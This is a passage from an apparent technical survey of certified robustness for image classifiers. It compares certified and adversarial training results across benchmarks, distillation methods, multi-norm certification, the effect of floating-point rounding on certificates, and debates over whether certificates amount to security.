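| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 / 72.41 | 89.18 / 72.42 | 67.49 / 56.10 / 55.99 | MTL-IBP: 78.82 / 67.69 / 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.71 / 35.93 | 78.95 / 42.48 | 48.51 / 35.48 / 35.28 | MTL-IBP: 54.28 / 36.02 / 35.41 |
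| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 / 33.16 | 46.79 / 33.16 | 26.77 / 19.84 / 19.82 | MTL-IBP: 35.97 / 28.49 / 27.73 |

On MNIST, certified training only slightly reduces standard accuracy and empirical robustness. At a radius of 0.1, TAPS is 0.3 percentage points below PGD in standard accuracy and 0.4 points below it in empirical robustness, and the verifier certifies 98.52% of the images.

Certified training lowers accuracy much more on CIFAR-10. The same network reaches 91.27% standard accuracy after ordinary training. At 2/255, PGD training lowers that by 2.6 points and MTL-IBP lowers it by 12.5. The MTL-IBP network is also 4.7 points less accurate than the PGD network under attack. At 8/255, MTL-IBP's standard accuracy is 24 points below PGD's.

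A well-trained adversarial baseline beats MTL-IBP by about six percentage points under attack at 8/255. MTL-IBP reaches 36.02%, close to the 35.93% reported for PGD, but that PGD result is unusually weak. De Palma trained the same network design with PGD on a different schedule and measured 41.62% under AutoAttack, with a similar standard accuracy of 78.16%. EDAC's result is also higher, at 42.48%.

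The two groups of networks also faced slightly different attacks. Mao and colleagues used AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks, and PGD plus the verifier's search for adversarial inputs on the certified networks. They found that the two attacks were about equally strong overall, but that the second was slightly stronger on certified networks. The choice of attack may therefore explain a small part of those networks' lower scores.

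Some of the reported progress in certified training came from uneven tuning. Earlier programs often computed the ordinary loss and the robust loss with different batch-normalisation statistics, and so on slightly different networks. Mao and colleagues corrected this, strengthened the penalty on large weights where networks overfitted, and tuned every method. IBP benefited more than the newer methods. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the gap in certified accuracy between IBP and the best newer method shrank from 0.52 points to 0.15. On CIFAR-10, it shrank from 0.47 to 0.13 at radius 8/255, and from 10.4 to 8.4 at 2/255. Mixing attacks with bounds therefore clearly raises certified accuracy at the small radius, but hardly does at the large one.

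The certified methods also fail on many of the same images. On MNIST at 0.3, 452 of the 10,000 test images had no certificate for any of the six networks. If the networks' failures were independent, the expected number would be about zero. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are harder to certify whatever the training method.

### Unproved, not broken

Mao and colleagues list the certified accuracy of every PGD and EDAC network as about 0%. This figure is based on only ten images per network, and the verifier ran out of time on each of them before reaching an answer.

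On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AutoAttack defeated the PGD network on 27.59% of the test images, including those the network misclassified without any attack. The other 72.41% have been neither successfully attacked nor proved robust. If we take the certified figure at face value, the PGD network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from about 0% to 72.41%, while the MTL-IBP network's must be between 64.41% and 67.69%. The PGD network may well be more robust, but no current verifier can prove it.

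Ten images is also a small sample. Even if a verifier could certify a quarter of all test images, it would fail on all ten randomly chosen ones about 6% of the time. De Palma tested 500 images, allowing up to 600 seconds for each. His verifier certified 1.2% of them for a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, and none at 8/255. But it certified 17.4% on TinyImageNet at 1/255, so verification can sometimes work on adversarially trained networks. The TinyImageNet network had trained with a heavier penalty on large weights, which may have made it easier to verify.

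These networks are hard to verify partly because many of their ReLUs switch on or off within the perturbation set. Mao and colleagues estimated the number by sampling 50 noisy copies of each image and counting the ReLUs that changed state. Sampling can miss some switches, but unlike a count based on box bounds, it doesn't include false ones caused by loose bounds. On MNIST, far fewer ReLUs switched after certified or adversarial training than after ordinary training. At a radius of 0.1, about a third as many switched in the IBP network as in the EDAC network. Certified training therefore simplifies the network's actual behavior near each image, as well as tightening the bounds on it.

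### Learning features from an adversarially trained teacher

De Palma tries to recover some of the accuracy that certified training loses by using knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher is a PGD-trained network with the same architecture as the student. The student minimizes the CC-IBP loss, which mixes the margins under attack with box bounds, plus a penalty for departing from the teacher.

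The penalty compares features, which are the values that enter the last affine layer. Let $t_i$ be the teacher's value for feature $i$ on the unaltered image. Ideally, the student's features would stay close to these values on every image in the perturbation set. Finding the largest departure exactly is another hard worst-case problem, so De Palma approximates it as follows:

1. Attack the student and record its features on the attacked image.
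2. Compute the IBP limits of each of the student's features over the perturbation set.
3. Pull both limits towards the value on the attacked image, keeping only a fraction α of the distance. Call the new limits $\underline h_i$ and $\overline h_i$.
4. For each feature, find which of the two limits is further from $t_i$, square that distance and add up the squares.

The resulting penalty is

$$R = \sum_i \max\Big\{(\underline h_i - t_i)^2,\; (\overline h_i - t_i)^2\Big\}$$

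The two-unit network from earlier shows how the penalty depends on α. The attack reaches (0.6, 0.3), where $h_1$ is 0.3 and $h_2$ is 0.2. The IBP intervals are 0.2 to 0.6 and 0 to 0.3. Suppose the teacher's features are 0.5 and 0.1. With α = 0, the penalty is computed from the attacked image alone and equals 0.05. With α = 1, it is computed from the full IBP intervals and equals 0.13. With α = 0.5, the intervals shrink to 0.25 to 0.45 and 0.1 to 0.25, and the penalty is 0.085.

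De Palma calls the combined method CC-Dist. In all his main experiments, he sets the penalty's weight to 5 divided by the number of features. The table compares CC-Dist with CC-IBP alone. All figures are averages over six training runs. ImageNet64 is ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Images and radius | Method | Standard | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% |
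| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31% | 30.00% | 26.45% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 26.41% | 16.75% | 13.56% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |

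All three accuracies rise together here, whereas certified training usually trades one for another. But at 8/255, only the gain in standard accuracy exceeds the variation between runs. Distillation also helped SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R. At the two small radii where De Palma tested them, standard accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.1 points and certified accuracy by about one point, though only MTL-IBP's certified gain clearly exceeded the variation between runs.

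The next table compares one CC-Dist student from each setting with its teacher. The certified figures cover only the first 500 test images.

| Images and radius | Network | Standard | Under AutoAttack | Certified (500 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
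| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Student | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Teacher | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Student | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

These 500 images are not always typical of the full test set. On ImageNet64, the student has certificates for 5.6% of them but for 13.96% of the whole set. The last column is therefore useful for comparing a student with its teacher, but not for comparison with the other columns.

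At 2/255, the student comes within three points of its teacher's accuracy under attack and gains certificates on nearly two thirds of the images, but it loses almost seven points of standard accuracy. At 8/255 it loses 23 points, so distillation closes little of the gap there.

The teacher has to be robust. When De Palma used a teacher with standard training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the student's standard accuracy was still 81.48%, but its certified accuracy was 62.52%, a point lower than with no teacher. A non-robust teacher therefore provides the gain in standard accuracy but makes the student less robust, harder to certify, or both.

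Distillation adds little to the training time on CIFAR-10, since the teacher takes about 37 minutes to train and the student takes roughly four and a half hours. It adds more to the verification time. De Palma estimates that verifying the whole test set at 2/255 takes 30 hours for the CC-Dist network and 20 hours for the CC-IBP network.

### Learning the teacher's probabilities instead

A simpler kind of distillation compares only the two networks' outputs. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, propose a method called AD-CERT with the loss

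$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_t(x)\,\|\,P_s(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\, L_{\text{IBP}}$$

$P_t(x)$ contains the teacher's class probabilities for the unaltered image, and $P_s(x_{\text{adv}})$ contains the student's for the attacked one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ. The student thus learns to respond to an attacked image as the teacher responds to the original. The IBP part does not involve the teacher.

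This loss resembles MTL-IBP, except that the teacher's probabilities replace the correct label in the attack term. With a label, the cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, so training always favors a larger margin. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives the correct class 80% and another class 10%, the student's best margin between them is log 8, about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with IBP.

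In all five settings, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network in their comparison. The table shows its CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet results beside De Palma's figures for CC-Dist.

| Images and radius | AD-CERT, standard / certified | CC-Dist, standard / certified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% / 65.08% | 81.55% / 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% / 35.84% | 55.13% / 35.52% |
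| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% / 28.19% | 43.78% / 27.88% |

AD-CERT's certified accuracy is less than half a point higher in each comparison, while its standard accuracy is 1.4 to 3.7 points lower. This looks more like a different trade-off between the two than a better method.

Melis and colleagues also retrained CC-Dist, using the same teacher, program and verifier for both methods. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy was 65.20% with AD-CERT and 59.80% with CC-Dist. Their headline gain of up to 5.40 points comes from this comparison. But 59.80% is almost five points below De Palma's own result for CC-Dist. Both methods used settings chosen for AD-CERT, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher could narrow the gap. The experiment is good evidence that CC-Dist is sensitive to its teacher or settings, but weaker evidence that AD-CERT is better.

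The comparison also depends on how strong the verifier is. At 2/255, De Palma's CC-Dist network withstood AutoAttack on 70.71% of the images, which leaves 6.1% neither successfully attacked nor proved robust. For AD-CERT, this undecided share is 3.3%, so a stronger verifier could reverse their order. At 8/255, attacks already succeed on about 63% of the images, and only 1.3% are undecided for CC-Dist and 0.9% for AD-CERT, so even a perfect verifier could add very little.

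### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Every method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so one pair of accuracies per method is of little use for comparing them. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare the methods' Pareto fronts. A network is on a method's front if no other network trained with that method does better on one accuracy without doing worse on the other. On a graph, the front is a curve of the best available trade-offs.

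These curves come from an automatic search that chose all the training settings together, with 300 trials for each method and dataset. Running a complete verifier in every trial would have taken too long, so the search ranked the networks by how many images IBP, CROWN-IBP or CROWN could certify. A complete verifier then tested the selected networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

The older methods are much better than their published scores indicated. For each method, the table shows one network from its CIFAR-10 curve next to its CTBENCH result.

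| Method and radius | CTBENCH, standard / certified | Kaulen and colleagues, standard / certified |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2/255 | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP, 2/255 | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| SABR, 2/255 | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| IBP, 8/255 | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |

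CROWN-IBP gained almost nine points of standard accuracy and four of certified accuracy from better settings alone. One important setting was the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the certified loss, which several later studies had dropped as unnecessary. In the new search, IBP and CROWN-IBP did better when the ordinary loss had more weight.

SABR's curve also includes a point with 81.96% standard and 64.11% certified accuracy, which SABR reaches without a teacher and which is close to CC-Dist's 81.55% and 64.60%. Careful tuning can therefore improve an older loss about as much as distillation improved CC-IBP. CC-Dist has not been tuned with the same search, so distillation might still improve a fully tuned method.

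At 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP give the best overall trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. SABR does better where standard accuracy is high, and MTL-IBP reaches the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined curve. IBP and CROWN-IBP are best at its high-accuracy end, but the differences are small throughout. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress in IBP-based training has stalled at 8/255 and that researchers should concentrate on this radius.

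Kaulen and colleagues also tested the effect of choosing training settings by their results on the test images, a common practice that inflates scores. CTBENCH and De Palma did this, as did Kaulen and colleagues in their main experiments. When they instead chose settings using a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images and used the test images only at the end, every curve was worse. Some of the drop may have come from training on fewer images. But tuning on the test images could easily produce the leads of a few tenths of a point that some papers report.

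Tuning on the test set leaves the certificates valid, but it makes certified accuracy a poor estimate of how often the network would be certified on new images.

Long verification times matter less to the comparison than researchers have assumed. Cutting the verification time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the final CIFAR-10 curves unchanged and reduced the total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208. Running fewer training trials harmed the results more.

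### Whether certified training improves empirical robustness

In the experiments so far, adding bounds to the loss usually lowers accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, the student networks trained by De Palma and by Melis and colleagues all do worse under AutoAttack than their teachers. The exception is MNIST at perturbation radius 0.3, where the AD-CERT student reaches 94.64% and its PGD-trained teacher 93.83%. TAPS reaches 94.66% in CTBENCH, but EDAC, the best adversarial method, reaches 95.02% with the same network.

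Distillation by itself can raise empirical robustness. When Melis and colleagues removed the IBP term from AD-CERT, a CIFAR-10 student trained at 2/255 reached 73.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.2 points more than its teacher. The student has to be trained on attacked images for this to work. When it learned to match the teacher's probabilities on unaltered images only, its accuracy under attack fell to 30.72% at 2/255 and 0.52% at 8/255, although its standard accuracy was higher than the teacher's.

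Bounds may be more useful when the training attack is weak. De Palma and colleagues had suspected that the IBP term in CC-IBP prevents catastrophic overfitting when the attack takes a single step. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), a later study by De Palma and others, tested this idea. When tuned for empirical robustness instead of certified accuracy, a certified-training method prevented catastrophic overfitting, and in some settings it matched training with multi-step attacks. The study also proposes a penalty on the size of the bounds that has a similar effect and takes less computation. Here the bounds are used to keep the loss well behaved near each image, and the final network need not be certifiable.

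Training a network to resist deliberate changes to its inputs can also affect how it handles accidental ones. Mao and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on 15 kinds of image corruption that none had seen in training. Compared with ordinary training, certified training greatly improved accuracy on some kinds and reduced it on others. It did better than adversarial training on images reduced to their edges and worse on images with stripes added. Networks with higher certified accuracy did not consistently handle corruptions better.

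### Larger networks and more data

The seven-layer network is small compared with those used in adversarial training, which has benefited greatly from scale. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using much larger networks and synthetic training images. It predicts that further scaling will raise this figure only slowly, towards a limit of about 90%. In a small test on attacked images, people also scored only about 90%, apparently because some of the images no longer matched their original labels.

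The best certified accuracy at the same radius is far lower. SortNet, which is built from distance-limited units, reaches 40.39%, and the best ReLU network, trained with AD-CERT, reaches 35.84%. Several differences besides certification contribute to the gap between these figures and 74%. On the seven-layer network, the best empirical robust accuracy is 42.48%, only 6.6 points above AD-CERT's certified accuracy. The other 31.5 points are the difference between two adversarially trained networks, and come from size, data and improvements in adversarial training.

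So far, certified training with box bounds has gained much less from larger or more modern networks than adversarial training has. In earlier experiments by Mao and others, doubling the width of an IBP-trained network barely changed its certified accuracy. De Palma tried CC-IBP on PreActResNet18, a standard residual network, at 2/255. CROWN certified 52.88% of the images, about the same as the 52.37% that fast verifiers certified for a seven-layer CC-IBP network in the 2023 study. But the residual network's standard accuracy was 73.40%, almost seven points lower than the seven-layer network's. He had tuned the residual network less thoroughly, and his complete verifier did not support it, so its real certified accuracy may be higher.

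A stronger teacher did not help either. On TinyImageNet, a PreActResNet18 teacher withstood PGD on 39.98% of the images, compared with 36.07% for the seven-layer teacher. But the PreActResNet18 teacher's student had lower standard accuracy (43.03% against 44.08%) and lower certified accuracy (26.09% against 27.40%). The PreActResNet18 teacher trained for 30 passes through the data and the seven-layer teacher for 100, which may explain part of the difference.

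Verification time also becomes a practical limit as datasets grow. De Palma estimates that verifying CC-Dist on the ImageNet64 test set would take 14 days on one graphics card, compared with under four days to train the student and about 30 hours to train the teacher.

More data looks more promising, at least for networks with built-in limits on sensitivity. De Palma cites work in which generated images raised the certified accuracy of SortNet-type networks at 8/255, the radius at which progress in box-based training has stalled. He thinks adversarially trained teachers might also help such networks, but has not yet tried them.

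## What a certificate does not cover

A certificate holds against any attack within the threat model, which the defender chooses. An attacker can still make changes outside the perturbation set, and the certificate gives no protection against them.

Suppose a network has a certificate for a photograph at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which covers changes of up to 8 brightness steps in each colour value. Adding 20 steps to the red value of every pixel makes the picture look slightly warmer, but it changes each red value by two and a half times as much as the certificate allows. Rotation changes some pixels far more. Turning a small picture by 10 degrees moves a point 10 pixels from the centre by about 1.7 pixels. Where a black object meets a white background, some pixels switch from black to white, a change of 255 steps. An ℓ∞ set large enough to include this rotated picture would also include every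 other possible picture. The network may still label both altered pictures correctly, but the certificate is no evidence that it will.

### Attacks that the training did not anticipate

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, adversarially trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them against attacks that most had not been trained on. They scored each network's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the accuracy achievable by training against that attack. Raising the ℓ∞ training radius from 8 to 32 brightness steps improved the score against ℓ∞ attacks from 82.6 to 88.1, but it lowered the score against ℓ2 attacks from 72.0 to 41.9 and the average score over six other attacks from 42.2 to 31.8.

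The paper's current version, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), offers 19 attacks that do not limit pixel changes directly, and uses eight of them as its main test. "Elastic" warps the image by moving its pixels. "Glitch" greys the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar. "Kaleidoscope" overlays coloured polygons. Each attack uses PGD to adjust the distortion's settings, such as the direction each pixel moves. The table shows accuracy on the full ImageNet task.

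| Network and training | Standard | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | Elastic | Glitch | Kaleidoscope | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 11.8% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 11.9% | 12.2% | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 39.1% | 21.4% | 16.1% | 19.2% |

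Adversarial training makes a ResNet-50 more robust to unforeseen attacks, but it helps much less than against the attack used in training. ConvNeXt, a larger and more modern network, has no measurable ℓ∞ robustness, yet it does better on the eight unforeseen attacks than either adversarially trained ResNet-50. A high ℓ∞ score is a poor guide to overall robustness. None of these networks had certified training, but a certificate for the same ℓ∞ set would not have covered the eight attacks.

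### Certifying several kinds of change

Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, tested how far certificates transfer between norms. They trained one network with SABR for ℓ∞ changes and another with an ℓ2 version of SABR, which searches for a damaging image within the ℓ2 limit and propagates a very small box around it. They then tried to certify each network for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes, where the ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. They chose the radii so that none of the three sets of allowed changes contains another.

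They also trained networks for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together, using methods they call CURE. CURE-Max computes both losses for each image and trains on the larger. CURE-Scratch adds two refinements:

- On images that the bounds already certify for one norm, it penalises differences between the margin bounds for the two norms.
- It compares each layer's certified-training update with the update that ordinary training would make. If the two point in similar directions, it mixes in part of the ordinary update.

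CURE-Finetune starts from a network trained for ℓ∞ and trains it further with the combined loss and the first refinement, using a fifth as many epochs as CURE-Scratch. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. An image counts in the last column only if it is certified for all three sets.

| Training | Standard | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 1.0 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
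| ℓ2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| CURE-Max | 51.5% | 33.9% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 16.8% |
| CURE-Scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

Each of the two networks trained for a single norm has almost no certificates for the other norm. The ℓ2 network's 0.0% for ℓ∞ probably reflects real failures as well as loose bounds, because the ℓ∞ set at 8/255 includes points at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the radius used to train that network.

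Training for both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 raises the share certified for all three sets from 3.5% to between 16.8% and 29.3%. CURE-Scratch loses little standard accuracy, while CURE-Finetune loses more than 11 percentage points. Covering more norms doesn't always reduce accuracy, though. On TinyImageNet, at smaller radii, a simpler method that trains half of each batch for ℓ∞ and half for ℓ2 gave the best result, raising the share certified for all three sets from 12.9% to 23.5% and standard accuracy from 28.3% to 30.5%.

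Verifiers can also handle rotation directly if the perturbation set is all rotations up to a given angle. On CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues certified 27.8% of images for rotations up to 10 degrees with the ℓ∞ network and 35.0% with CURE-Joint, which trains on a weighted sum of the two losses. The average certified share over three combinations of rotation, shear, scaling, contrast and brightness changes was 28.1% for the ℓ∞ network, 32.9% for CURE-Scratch and 34.9% for CURE-Joint. None of the networks had trained on these changes, so multi-norm training transfers somewhat.

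Certified robustness transfers less reliably to patches. When an attacker may replace any 2-by-2-pixel square, neither single-norm network had any certificates on CIFAR-10. CURE-Joint reached 0.2%, CURE-Scratch 10.1% and the half-and-half method 16.0%. Jiang and colleagues don't claim universal robustness. Someone still has to define each new kind of change and check the network against it with a suitable verifier.

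### Certified accuracy and new inputs

Jiang and colleagues define certified accuracy as an average over the whole distribution of images, which a test set can only estimate. The MTL-IBP network was certified robust on 64.41% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. A similar result on 500 images, the size of De Palma's smaller sample, would have a margin of about 4.2 points.

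These margins are reliable only if new images come from the same source as the test images and nobody used the test images to choose the training settings. If the camera or the weather changes, the estimate may no longer apply.

A user can instead compute a certificate for each new image. But the correct label of a new image is unknown, so the certificate shows only that the prediction is stable. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists certified predictions and certified correct predictions separately for perturbations of limited ℓ2 distance, so readers can calculate how often a certified prediction is right.

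| Data | Standard accuracy | Certified, right or wrong | Certified and right | Share of certified predictions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.40% | 95.74% | 95.40% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.74% | 46.12% | 35.95% | 77.9% |
| HIGGS | 71.91% | 82.88% | 62.69% | 75.6% |

On HIGGS, the network's prediction is certified but wrong for about a fifth of all test inputs, and these make up roughly 72% of its errors. A certificate is more informative on CIFAR-10, where knowing that a prediction is certified raises the chance that it is right from 58% to 78%. These percentages come from unaltered test inputs and might not hold if an attacker chose the inputs.

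### When rounding breaks a proof

Most certificates assume that the network computes with real numbers, but computers round almost every result. Rounding can make the outputs for two extremely close inputs differ by a fixed amount, so the network that actually runs has no finite Lipschitz constant. Murray asked whether the usual slack in Lipschitz certificates covers this error. He tested a certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness for real-number arithmetic.

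For each of three image networks, Murray found 30 pairs of nearby inputs that the network labelled differently when run, even though the certifier had declared one input in each pair robust. The radii were tiny, between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At the radii normally used for these networks, he searched for ordinary image files that would contradict a certificate and found none.

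The danger is greater if an attacker supplies the network. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, representable numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding 1,000,000 to either 0.30 or 0.33 gives 1,000,000.3125 after rounding. Subtracting the million then leaves 0.3125 in both cases, which erases the original difference of 0.03.

Murray used this effect to sabotage an MNIST network. He added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. Adding constants does not alter a Lipschitz constant, so the certifier did not detect the change. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that radius that the network labelled differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on FashionMNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.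 The search can miss cases, so the true numbers may be higher.

His repair adds an allowance for rounding to the Lipschitz check. The prediction at $x$ receives a certificate only if, for every rival class $i$,

$$\hat m_i(x) - L_i\,\varepsilon - E_{\text{centre}} - E_{\text{set}} > 0$$

Here $\hat m_i(x)$ is the margin the computer calculates, and $L_i$ bounds how fast the real-number margin can change. $E_{\text{centre}}$ allows for rounding error at $x$, and $E_{\text{set}}$ allows for rounding error at any altered image in the perturbation set.

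Murray computes both allowances layer by layer. Each layer can magnify the error it receives by roughly the Lipschitz constant of its weights, and adds some rounding error of its own. He also checks that no number becomes too large for the computer to store. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that applies it.

The allowances for rounding error use worst-case estimates, so the certifier rejects some inputs on which rounding would do no harm. Before deployment, a developer can reduce these rejections by running the same network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how far the 32-bit values differ. The table gives the share of test inputs that are both certified and correctly classified.

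| Data and ℓ2 radius | Ignoring rounding | With allowances | With allowances and 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| FashionMNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS, 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |

The allowances for rounding error eliminate few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where they eliminate more than half of those for correct predictions. Murray attributes this more to the data than to the network, because a network with the same architecture lost less than one point on handwritten characters. CIFAR-10 inputs are large compared with the certified radius, and rounding errors grow with the size of the input.

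The repaired certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches and took a few milliseconds per input. But it certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, so networks that run at low precision for speed would need a tighter method. The theory also covers only fully connected networks with simple activation functions, while most experiments on certified training use convolutional networks.

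### Whether certified robustness amounts to security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They accept that the proofs are valid, but object that people who deploy these systems may expect far more than the proofs establish.

Cullen and colleagues point out that a user can't tell from a certificate whether someone has tampered with an input. A wrongly classified adversarial image can have a certificate, and a classifier that always gives the same answer has one for every input. They conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on.

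If the threat model holds, a certificate for a received image can show that tampering did not change the network's prediction. When an attacker can move an image by at most ε and the received image has a certified radius of at least ε, the original lies inside the certified region, so the network gives both images the same label. That label may still be wrong, because the network may have misclassified the original too. An attacker who can move the image further than ε can also push it far into the region the network assigns to a wrong class, where it may receive a large certificate.

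Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who knows the certified radius can search for adversarial examples more efficiently by looking only outside it. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, which is sensible for a service that keeps its network secret. But an attacker who has the network can usually compute the certificates, and most robustness tests assume such an attacker. In either case, no search can succeed inside the certified region.

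Another objection is that attackers can switch to a different kind of change. A certificate for one norm may give very little protection against another, as the conversions between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii showed, and Cullen and colleagues add that ℓp sets are unlikely to cover rotations and translations. The best available reply is CURE, which showed that one network can have certificates for several norms and for some rotations. But the defender still has to anticipate every kind of change an attacker might use, and even the best CURE network had certificates for all three norms on fewer than a third of CIFAR-10 images.

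Many certified radii for photographs are also too small to cover changes that people cannot see. For example, an ℓ2 radius of 1 on full-size ImageNet pictures does not cover a change of one brightness step to every value. On MNIST, however, networks have certificates for over 90% of digits at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, or 76 brightness steps, a change that anyone would notice. Small certificates still rule out some attacks, and Cullen and colleagues concede that this is a partial improvement.

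Even a large radius is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the classes are. A radius of 2 might reach every other image in one dataset and none in another. Developers can partly address this by measuring the distances between images of different classes. But sometimes no radius gives a useful boundary between classes, because the set of perturbations within the radius has the wrong shape.

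Suppose a classifier reads grey letters that are 40 brightness steps darker than their background. An ℓ∞ radius of 20 steps lets an attacker lighten the letter and darken the background until the whole image is one shade of grey. An "A" and a "B" on the same background would both become this blank image, so no classifier can be robust for both at that radius. Yet brightening the whole image by 50 steps leaves the letter readable. An ℓ∞ set large enough to include that shift would also include the blank image, so no classifier could be robust for both letters. A useful specification would allow the large shift in overall brightness but only small independent changes to each pixel.

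Cullen and colleagues also doubt that certification is practical. They say interval methods take too much time and memory for complex networks, and that users have few ways to compare the main approaches. The annual verification competition compares running times but leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz methods. The objection about computation applies more to complete verifiers than to certificates in general. IBP and Lipschitz certificates take little more computation than an ordinary prediction, but these methods restrict the network or lower its accuracy, which a comparison of running times would not show.

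Cullen and colleagues' broadest claim is that the word "guarantee" may make users complacent about other security measures. They support it by analogy with privacy guarantees, which companies can use as advertising, but cite no study of people using certified classifiers. Researchers could reply that they write for specialists who understand the limits, but Cullen and colleagues answer that other people will eventually rely on the same systems. A developer can reduce the risk by publishing the perturbation set, the radius, the certified accuracy on relevant data and the arithmetic that the proof assumes. Even then, a robustness certificate does not stop anyone from copying the network through repeated queries.

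## Text, control and language models

Certified training can be applied beyond images, but it needs a set of inputs that a simple shape can enclose and an output that a bound can constrain. Researchers have used the same interval bounds to train text classifiers that withstand changed words and controllers that withstand noisy sensors. Large language models are much harder to certify, and work on them relies mainly on random sampling.

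### Putting words in a box

A text classifier first turns each word into a list of numbers called a word vector. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace every word with one of up to eight similar words. The median film review in the IMDB collection then has about $10^{31}$ versions, and the classifier has to label all of them correctly as positive or negative.

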